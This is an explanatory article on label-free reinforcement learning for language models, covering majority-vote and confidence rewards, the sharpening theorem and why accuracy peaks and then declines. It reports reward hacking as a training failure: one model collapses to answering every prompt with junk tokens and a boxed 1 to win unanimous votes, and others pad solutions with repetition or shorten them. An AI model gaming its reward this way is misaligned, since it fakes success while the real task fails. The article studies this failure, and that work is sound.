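# What determines when accuracy peaks in label-free reinforcement learning

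## What label-free reinforcement learning is and where its accuracy peaks

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on problems that have no answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, a program computes rewards from those attempts alone, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the higher-reward attempts more likely. Usually, an attempt is rewarded if its final answer matches the model's most frequent answer to that problem. Since 2025, researchers have used several names for the technique, including test-time reinforcement learning, self-rewarded training and unsupervised RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

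In label-free reinforcement learning, accuracy on problems outside the training set usually rises early in a run, sometimes as fast as it would with correct answers supplied for training. It then falls, while the self-generated reward keeps rising. Getting the gain without the loss requires knowing what determines when accuracy peaks. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics, where a program can easily extract and compare final answers. Numbers from these runs may not carry over to much larger models or to other subjects.

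### Training with an answer key

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same question can produce different answers. For example, the model might be asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, for the squares of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes, say, eight solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

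A method called policy gradient turns those rewards into learning. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a chooser of outputs, written π with parameters θ. For a problem x with N sampled solutions y₁ to y_N, the update moves θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make solution y_i more probable. The advantage, A_i, is a number that scales this change, and a negative value reverses it, making the solution less probable. The simplest choice for A_i is the solution's reward minus the average reward for that problem.

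Many of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each solution only with the others sampled for the same problem, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all the solutions to a problem score alike, the standard deviation of their scores is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large.

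### Replacing the key with a vote

Answer keys are expensive, and Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes that they become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. Two groups working at the same time in 2025 arrived at the same substitute. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called theirs test-time reinforcement learning; Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training. In both, the program collects the N final answers to a problem, finds the most common one, and treats it as if it were the key:

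$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\hat a]$$

Here **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is called the majority-vote reward, although the winning answer only has to be the most common one and can have well under half the votes. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

Suppose the eight solutions to the squares question end in 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 6, 40 and 44. The answer 8 wins with three votes, so three solutions get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, which gives the solutions ending in 8 a GRPO advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. Since 8 is correct, an answer key would have produced the same update. If there were three 9s and two 8s instead, the update would push the model towards 9 and make the two correct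 solutions less likely, along with the other three. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the penalty for a solution that disagrees with all the others. If seven of the eight solutions agree, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether or not it is correct. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no update from its reward.

The program takes a new vote among the current model's solutions at every step, so the stand-in key can change during training. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 solutions for the vote and train on 32 of them, whereas Shafayat and colleagues vote with 32 and train on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues also leave solutions with no readable final answer out of the vote, and drop a problem if none of its solutions has one.

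These methods assume that the majority vote is right more often than a single attempt, and early in training they raise accuracy. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, directly on test questions with the answers withheld. Its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Across their benchmarks, the trained model's average single attempt also beat the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts, so the method had done more than teach the model to reproduce its first set of majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also found that label-free methods recover most of the gain from training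 with an answer key.

Besides voting, a second family of self-generated rewards scores the model's confidence while it writes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several of these in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* An entropy reward favours low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on few candidate tokens at each position. Self-certainty, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used as the only reward, measures how far the next-token distribution is from a uniform one, averaged over the solution. It measures this distance with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the solution, which favours short solutions because each additional token can only lower the product.

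### How often the vote is right

Two numbers describe the quality of a vote, and they can be far apart. Zuo and colleagues defined both, and He and colleagues wrote them as formulas. For M problems with true answers a*₁ to a*_M and N solutions to each,

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a^*_i]$$

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{ij} = r^{\text{key}}_{ij}\big]$$

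where r_ij is the majority-vote reward of solution j to problem i, and r^key_ij is the reward that an answer key would have given it. Label accuracy counts problems and reward accuracy counts solutions.

In the first vote above, label accuracy and reward accuracy are both 1. In the second, where the wrong answer 9 beats the correct answer 8 by three votes to two, label accuracy is 0. Reward accuracy is 3/8, because the three solutions with other wrong answers (6, 40 and 44) correctly got a reward of 0. In general, if the vote is right, every reward on the problem is right. If the vote is wrong, solutions with the winning answer are rewarded by mistake and correct solutions mistakenly get 0, so reward accuracy is 1 − m − c, where m is the share of solutions with the winning answer and c is the share with the correct one.

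This is how a bad vote can come with mostly accurate rewards. When Zuo and colleagues started training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy was 37 per cent and reward accuracy 92 per cent. The model's answers were widely scattered, and the most frequent one made up only 16.6 per cent of the total. If that figure also holds for the problems with a wrong vote, the rule predicts a reward accuracy just under 90 per cent, close to the measured value. They call the effect a "lucky hit": a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label still gets the zero it should get. (He and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a correct answer that loses the vote and receives an "appropriate" zero. That example is a slip, since a key would have given the answer a 1 and their own formula counts it as an error.)

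A reward accuracy of 92 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. When the vote on a problem is wrong, the only accurate rewards are zeros, and every 1 goes to a wrong answer. Reward accuracy also depends on how scattered the model's answers are. As the answers to such a problem converge, m rises towards 1 and reward accuracy falls towards 0, even if the winning answer never changes.

Computing either number requires an answer key, so researchers who use them have a key and hide it from the training algorithm. Someone without a key can measure how often the model's answers agree with each other but not how often they are right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, without outside supervision, one cannot in general identify the part of the error that comes from the model's preferred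 answer being wrong rather than from chance in a small sample.

### A run that rises and falls

The clearest early record of the turn is the main experiment of Shafayat and colleagues. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on 17,398 competition problems from a collection released with *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning. The makers of that collection had reworked the problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes answers easy to compare. (It also means that any fixed integer is a well-formed answer to every problem in the set.)

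Each training step used 16 problems with 32 solutions each, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and a small KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from the base model. The algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which is related to GRPO. It subtracts the average reward of the other solutions from each solution's reward, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards as GRPO does. A second run used the same problems with their real answers. The researchers measured accuracy during training on three competition sets outside the training data (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC), with 32 attempts per problem.

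At first, accuracy rose at about the same rate in both runs. The label-free run peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at roughly double the base model's accuracy and about three quarters of the level the answer-key run eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell, while the answer-key run kept improving gradually. The peak came at nearly the same step on the different held-out sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance on one small test.

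When accuracy began to fall, the majority-vote reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence between the model under training and the base model. The optimisation was succeeding, because the model had found a way to make its answers agree without solving the problems. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and `\boxed{1}`, the notation these models use to mark a final answer. Its complete output for the question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Always answering 1 makes every vote unanimous, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model isn't trained to make the text before it coherent.

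Shafayat and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse when they trained the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems, and He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using GRPO and no KL penalty. The result does depend on the training problems. On a set of 12,000 generally easier ones, the 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much as it did with answer-key training, and its accuracy fell only when the run went beyond two passes through the data.

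### Peak, divergence and collapse

Researchers use "collapse" loosely for at least three different events, which need not happen together. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, use it both for the decline that starts after step 400 to 600 and for the boxed 1s at step 1,200.

The peak step is the training step at which true accuracy on held-out problems is highest, and where training would ideally stop.

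Divergence is the point after which the self-generated reward keeps rising but true accuracy does not. It is defined by direction because the reward is at or above true accuracy on the training problems from the first step, in both healthy and failing runs. This is because the average majority-vote reward on a problem is m, the share of the winning answer, and the share of correct answers cannot exceed m. A rising reward alone does not show that a run is failing, since a model that gets better at mathematics also gives more consistent answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tracked the majority-vote reward while Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on real answers, and the reward climbed nearly as high as in the label-free run, although training on real answers does not optimise it. Divergence can also come slightly before or after the peak step, since researchers often measure divergence on the training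 problems and the peak on held-out ones.

Collapse is the late state in which the reward is near its maximum and true accuracy has fallen far below its peak. Ding describes, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses, the extreme form in which the model gives the same answer to every problem, whatever the input. Near-total agreement among a model's answers to the same problem is not enough to count as collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it came to answer nearly every problem consistently, and its accuracy stayed high.

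He and colleagues mark collapse at the step where reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. When the vote on a problem is right, every reward on that problem is right too, so reward accuracy can never be lower than label accuracy. It can therefore drop below 1 per cent only if the vote is wrong on more than 99 per cent of the problems, and a run that began with a fair share of right votes reaches that point only after losing nearly all of them. In the run of Shafayat and colleagues, the peak and the divergence were close together, and the boxed 1s were recorded some 600 to 800 steps later, though that end state may have begun well before anyone looked. A change of settings could delay the last stage by hundreds of steps without moving the peak. Many published comparisons of settings report when a run collapsed, which is only indirect evidence of when its accuracy peaked.

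### Steps, problems and passes

Runs are also hard to compare because their length is measured in steps. A step is one round of sampling and training, and the experimenter chooses its size.

| Run | Problems per step | Solutions per problem | Solutions per step | Steps per pass over 17,398 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 512 | about 1,087 |
| He and colleagues, default | 64 | 8 | 512 | about 272 |
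| *DAPO* | 512 | 16 | 8,192 | about 34 |

The settings in the first two rows require about the same amount of sampling, since each produces 512 solutions a step, but the second goes through the dataset four times as fast. In the first row, accuracy peaks at 400 to 600 steps. At 16 problems a step, that is 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or 37 to 55 per cent of one pass through the dataset. The model would see that many problems in 100 to 150 steps at 64 problems a step, or in 13 to 19 steps at 512, the number *DAPO* used for its own runs.

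If the program works through the set without repeats, as is usual, the model had not seen any problem twice when its accuracy began to fall, so repeated training on the same problems cannot explain that peak.

Which of two runs lasts longer can depend on whether training is measured in steps, problems or solutions. He and colleagues combined all the settings that had made training more stable, and the run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, slightly earlier than the boxed 1s at step 1,200. But it had trained on far more problems by then, 64,000 against 19,200, which is about 3.7 passes through the data (they say roughly four) against 1.1. The two runs are close again in solutions, at 512,000 and 614,400, if the stable run kept the default of eight per problem. The right measure depends on what causes accuracy to fall, which is still disputed.

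The size of a step can vary even within one paper. He and colleagues use 64 problems per step by default, 32 when they vary the size of the dataset, and 40 when they compare training on test questions with ordinary training. A step can also include more than one parameter update. By default they make a single update from all 64 problems, but in some runs they split the same batch into smaller pieces and update after each, making as many as 64 updates in one step.

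## How self-generated rewards sharpen a model's answers

On any one problem, the majority vote returns the answer the model already gives most often. From this, He and colleagues proved that if training keeps rewarding the majority answer to a problem, the model ends up giving that answer every time, right or wrong. They call this sharpening, because the model's probability concentrates on the answers that were already most likely. Sharpening alone can make accuracy rise and then fall, but it can't explain a fall to near zero or all of the early gain.

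### The sharpening theorem

The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. For a fixed reward, the best possible policy has a known form:

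$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The optimum only reweights solutions that the reference model could already write.

With a majority-vote reward, r is either 1 or 0. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

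$$m^* = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

The odds m/(1 − m) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with 30 per cent of the probability, its share rises to 54 per cent. If the new model then becomes the reference and the calculation is repeated, the share rises to 76 per cent, and a further repetition raises it to 90 per cent.

The theorem depends on this repetition. At each step the reference is the current model, so the penalty charges only for the distance moved in that step. With the base model as a permanent reference, the share in the example would stop at 54 per cent. (What β does in practice is a separate question, since many runs have no KL penalty.)

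A single update doesn't reach the optimum, so He and colleagues assume that it covers some fraction s of the distance from m to m*. Once the majority answer is dominant, the remaining probability ε = 1 − m shrinks at each step according to

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} \approx \varepsilon_k\,\big[1 - s\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})\big]$$

ε shrinks by about the same proportion at every step, which is geometric convergence. The theorem's factor, e^(−1/β), is the special case s = 1, in which every step reaches its optimum.

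In the limit, the model gives its initial majority answer to each problem with probability 1. The solutions that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The theorem therefore does not predict incoherent text, or the same answer to every problem, which is how Shafayat and colleagues' run ended.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is a stable majority, meaning that the answer that wins the vote at the start wins it at every later step. The second is effective learning, which the theorem states as m increasing at every step. That condition is too weak, because m can keep increasing and still level off at 80 per cent. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 100 per cent.

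He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, training on one at a time. They drew 1,024 solutions per step, so chance had little effect on the vote. On each problem, the majority answer never changed. It began with 7 to 15 per cent of the votes, gained share at each of the first ten steps, and had reached 98.5 to 99.8 per cent by step 50.

Ordinary runs vote with far fewer solutions, eight in the default setting of He and colleagues, and then the leader can change. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often this happens when two answers start close together. Whichever answer wins a vote becomes more likely, so a lucky streak can put the runner-up ahead, after which the reward widens its lead. In their simplest model, where each answer has its own parameter and the gap and the steps are small,

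$$\Pr(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, η is the step size, and σ summarises the noise of the votes. Smaller steps protect the initial leader, because the chance results of more votes average out before the race is over. In one illustration with ten possible answers and eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30 per cent of the runs.

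In a real network the answers share parameters, so updates to the trailing answers can shift the gap between the leading two, and the runner-up can win even without luck. Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions on multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single token and no reasoning text. They kept training on 1,792 questions where one answer had reached 95 per cent probability, and the top answer did not change on any of them.

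It is therefore reasonable to assume that the majority answer will stay the same when its lead is large, but not when the vote is close. Sampling more answers for each vote makes the initial leader more likely to stay ahead, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it can't correct the result on a problem where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

### How fast one problem sharpens

The theorem gives only the end state. Explaining a peak also requires knowing how fast different problems approach that state, which Ding derives for the simplest case of one problem, two possible answers and three samples per vote. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. On average, the update changes z by p(1 − p) times the difference between the probability that a correct sample is rewarded and the probability that a wrong one is.

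A correct sample misses the reward only if both of the others are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². A wrong sample misses it only if both of the others are correct, which has probability p². The difference is [1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] = 2p − 1, so the average push, or drift, is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so the model's answers to each problem move towards the current majority answer. The drift is zero at one half, where the votes for the two answers cancel out on average. It also approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because the samples nearly always agree and there is little left to reinforce. It is strongest at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79, where its size is about 0.096.

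F is the drift for the plain policy gradient, which uses the reward as the advantage. With three samples, subtracting the group's mean reward multiplies F by two thirds, and GRPO multiplies it by √2, so the choice of algorithm changes the drift's speed but not its shape. Voting over more samples changes the shape somewhat, but each problem still moves towards its current majority answer.

Since a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, the probability itself follows

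$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. Near p = 1 the speed is proportional to (1 − p)², so the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/t. That is slower than geometric. Ding's equation leads to the same end state as the theorem but breaks its assumption that every update covers a fixed minimum fraction of the distance. In the four test runs of He and colleagues the decline was closer to geometric, with the remaining share halving every five to nine steps after step 20.

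### A peak from sharpening alone

The following example is calculated from Ding's equation and is not a published finding. Suppose that each problem in a set has two possible answers. On 60 per cent of the problems, the model starts with a probability of 0.60 on the correct answer. On the other 40 per cent, it starts at 0.49, so the wrong answer has a slight majority. Assume that each problem sharpens independently and without sampling noise.

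| Time t | Correct on right-majority problems | Correct on wrong-majority problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 49% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 76% | 47% | 64.2% |
| 19.5 (peak) | 88% | 39% | 68.6% |
| 30 | 94% | 22% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 97% | 6% | 60.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy rises by 13 percentage points and then loses about two thirds of that gain, although no problem's majority answer changes. The model first sharpens its answers on problems where a clear majority is correct. At the start, the probability of a correct answer changes about nine times as fast on problems where it is 0.60 as on those where it is 0.49, because the drift is weak near one half. By the time the wrong majorities grow quickly, the correct ones have little room left to grow.

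Under sharpening, whether and when accuracy peaks depends on how confident the model is on the problems it gets wrong, relative to those it gets right. If the wrong majorities were as clear as the right ones, with the correct answer starting at 0.40, accuracy would climb steadily from 52 to 60 per cent with no peak. If the wrong majorities were even narrower, with the correct answer starting at 0.499 instead of 0.49, accuracy would peak later, at t ≈ 29 instead of 19.5, and higher, at about 74.5 per cent. The example also leaves out chance. With three samples, the vote on a problem at 0.49 is right 48.5 per cent of the time, so in an actual run the model could move towards the correct answer on many of these problems.

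Whatever the starting values, if each problem's majority answer stays the same, sharpening brings accuracy to the share of problems whose majority answer was right at the start. Here that share is 60 per cent, slightly above the starting accuracy. Unless nearly all the majority answers were wrong at the start, a collapse to near zero needs another cause. The leading candidate is that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others, because the problems share parameters.

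One test that He and colleagues offer in support of the theorem illustrates this gap. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, computed the rewards once, and used them unchanged for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy on three held-out competition sets fell to zero. The theorem does not predict that fall, because a model that had only become certain of its initial majority answers would still have solved the held-out problems on which those answers were right.

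### Training on one problem at a time

The most direct evidence for sharpening comes from runs on single problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, with eight solutions per pass. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. On 22 of the 25 problems, training didn't change whether the greedy answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

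These runs used the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution as the reward, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy, instead of the majority vote. The result therefore supports the general idea of sharpening but doesn't test the theorem about votes. The evidence for that theorem is the four problems with 1,024 solutions each. The three changes also fit the general idea of sharpening. On the two problems that ended up right, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct throughout training, even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that ended up wrong, the highest-reward solution kept switching between correct and incorrect.

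In a second experiment, He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each alone. They then tested it on the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. The model now answered both correctly, although it had never trained on them and was being rewarded for wrong answers on other problems. These two problems were favourable tests because the model's most confident solutions to them were already right. Even so, the experiment shows that sharpening a model's answers to one problem can also sharpen its answers to others, which is harder to fit into a theory that treats problems in isolation.

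The theorem describes repeated training on the same problem, so it would hardly apply to large training sets unless sharpening on one problem carried over to others. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked before the model had finished one pass through the data, so any sharpening before the peak had to carry over in this way.

### Beating the base model's vote

If training only sharpened a model's answers, its final accuracy would equal that of the base model's majority vote, but the model trained by Zuo and colleagues beat that vote. A study by He and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more solutions per vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 solutions was right on 50.8 per cent of the problems, while after majority-vote training its average single attempt was right 68.1 per cent of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3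 and 48.9 per cent. More votes would not have closed the gap, since going from 32 to 1,024 solutions improved the larger model's vote by less than two points and made the smaller model's slightly worse.

He and colleagues label these results AIME 2024, probably by mistake. The trained accuracies, 48.9 and 68.1 per cent, are exactly those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition set. For AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues report 15.8 and 40.2 per cent.

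Sharpening alone can raise a model's accuracy above that of the base model's majority vote. In the two-group example, accuracy peaks at 68.6 per cent although the initial vote is right on only 60 per cent of the problems, because the model still sometimes answers correctly on many of the problems where a wrong answer won narrowly. This is unlikely to explain the real result, however. Even with perfect accuracy on every problem where the vote was right, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 35 per cent on the problems where the vote was wrong to reach its reported score. The base model averaged only 35.6 per cent over all the AMC problems, including the ones it did best on.

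There is also more direct evidence that majority answers change for the better. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the accuracy of its majority vote rose along with that of its single attempts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites another of their results, in which the 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote over 64 solutions improved from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on MATH-500. The vote could not have become more accurate if the majority answers had stayed the same, so some of what the model learned from one problem must have corrected its answers to others.

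### Why wrong votes do so little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains how that can happen. It argues that the unit to study is the whole batch, because the training algorithm adds up the gradients from many problems and applies the sum to shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems' gradients accounted for the rest.

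A wrong vote therefore has little influence on its own problem. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority but some correct solutions. To a first approximation, the update from the votes still raised expected accuracy on 82 per cent of them.

The update from majority-vote rewards can differ from the answer-key update only because of problems where the majority answer is wrong. If the resulting gradient errors on B problems point in unrelated directions, their sum grows in proportion to √B, as in a random walk. The answer-key gradients share a component, and its sum grows in proportion to B. In a large enough batch, this shared component dominates even if many votes are wrong. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it began to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems, well below the 256 in each training step.

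The paper compares the directions of the two updates using their cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Two answer-key updates computed from different problems had a cosine of 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its problem. After correction for this sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the answer-key update was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

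In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20 per cent of the answer-key rewards at random left the direction of the expected update intact. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, reduced the update's cosine with the right direction to 0.29. With about 31 per cent flipped by this rule, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed partly away from the right direction. The damage depends much more on whether errors push the model the same way across problems than on how many errors there are.

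Majority answers on held-out problems improved as this account predicts. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the vote would produce. It became wrong on only 4.4 per cent of the problems where it had been right.

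However, the analysis stops at step 20, after 5,120 problems, while the accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The results of the two kinds of training had also begun to differ. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of the vote over 64 solutions from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while answer keys raised it to 84.5 per cent. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors added up slightly faster than they would in a random walk, so near-perfect agreement at each step is compatible with a slow drift in a shared direction. Such a drift could later cause the decline, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

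### How other rewards fail

Rewards based on confidence rather than votes also sharpen the model, but they can favour a particular writing style on every problem. He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same training problems and tuning the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
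| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Probability | High product of all token probabilities | Very short solutions |

Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward more predictable text. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is gentler than the other confidence rewards because it compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution instead of directly maximising the probability of what the model wrote. Their argument that the other rewards must sharpen the model doesn't apply to self-certainty, since a more probable solution doesn't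 always get a higher self-certainty score.

The probability reward fails because it favours short solutions. The model learns to write less, until its solutions are too brief to work through a problem. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the penalty for length. But repeated text is easy to predict, so the model can raise its average by padding a solution with repetitions. He et al. propose fixing the probability reward by using the average log-probability instead. But that is the same as their trajectory-level entropy reward, so the model would probably start repeating itself rather than shortening its solutions.

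These failures resemble the rule-based errors in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, because brevity and repetition are rewarded in the same way on every problem. That paper also measured the cosine between self-certainty's expected update and the answer-key update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It was 0.90, against 0.997 for majority voting, and rose to 0.97 after a correction for solution length, so self-certainty partly rewards length on every problem. Yet in the comparison by He and colleagues, accuracy declined about as slowly under self-certainty as under majority voting, so the direction of the first updates is not enough to predict how quickly accuracy will decline.

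## What the base model already knows

Sharpening starts from the answers a base model prefers, so the base model is the obvious place to look for what determines when accuracy peaks. He et al. argue that the model prior, rather than any engineering choice, determines when a run collapses. This claim is hard to test because researchers use "prior" for several properties, and the models they compare tend to differ in many ways.

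### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

He and colleagues define the prior in words: whether the model's initial confidence aligns with correctness. To make this exact, let m_i be the probability that the untrained model gives to its most common answer to problem i. The prior is the relation, across the training problems, between m_i and whether that answer is correct. A simple summary is the gap

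$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}(m_i \mid \text{majority right}) - \mathrm{mean}(m_i \mid \text{majority wrong})$$

A large positive gap means the model is much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The prior depends on both the model and the problems, since the same model can be well calibrated on school algebra and badly calibrated on olympiad geometry.

Researchers often use three quantities as proxies for what the base model already knows. Average accuracy is the share of single attempts that are correct, and label accuracy is the share of majority answers that are correct. Output entropy measures how spread out the model's probability is, and it is the only one of the three that needs no answer key.

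The table compares three imaginary models, each facing ten problems with two possible answers. All three are right on 60 per cent of single attempts. The last column assumes that the model's answers to each problem sharpen independently, following the equation from the previous section, and that each vote includes enough attempts that chance does not matter.

| Model | Chance of a correct answer | Label accuracy | Gap Δ | Entropy of the answers | Accuracy during training |
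|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 100% | no wrong majorities | 0.97 bits | Climbs to 100% |
| B | 96% on six, 6% on four | 60% | 2 points | 0.28 bits | Stays near 60% |
| C | 70% on six, 45% on four | 60% | 15 points | 0.93 bits | Climbs to 65%, then returns to 60% |

A and B have the same average accuracy, but the majority answer is wrong on four questions in B and none in A, so training helps A greatly and B hardly at all. B and C have the same label accuracy, but only C's accuracy peaks during training, because its wrong majorities are narrow and grow slowly. A and C have nearly the same entropy, but their final accuracies differ by 40 points, so entropy doesn't distinguish the good case from the bad one either.

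In real models, too, average accuracy before training is not always enough to predict which model will improve. Wang and colleagues applied Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method to 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 53.6 to 46.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is half the size but had much more mathematics in its pre-training, rose from 55.2 to 65.9 per cent.

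### Comparing base models

He and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training 11 models on the DAPO problems with the majority-vote reward. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version of it, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, improved at first and collapsed later.

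The pattern is less clear across the full set of models. The table compares them by training stage. Instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow users' requests.

| Training stage | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Reward reaches 1 by step 180 | Fails first, by step 40 |
| Extra mathematics pre-training | Reward stays between 0.3 and 0.6 | Fails second |
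| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Reward stays between 0.3 and 0.6 | Fails third |
| Instruction-tuned | Reward reaches 1 by step 180 | Fails last |

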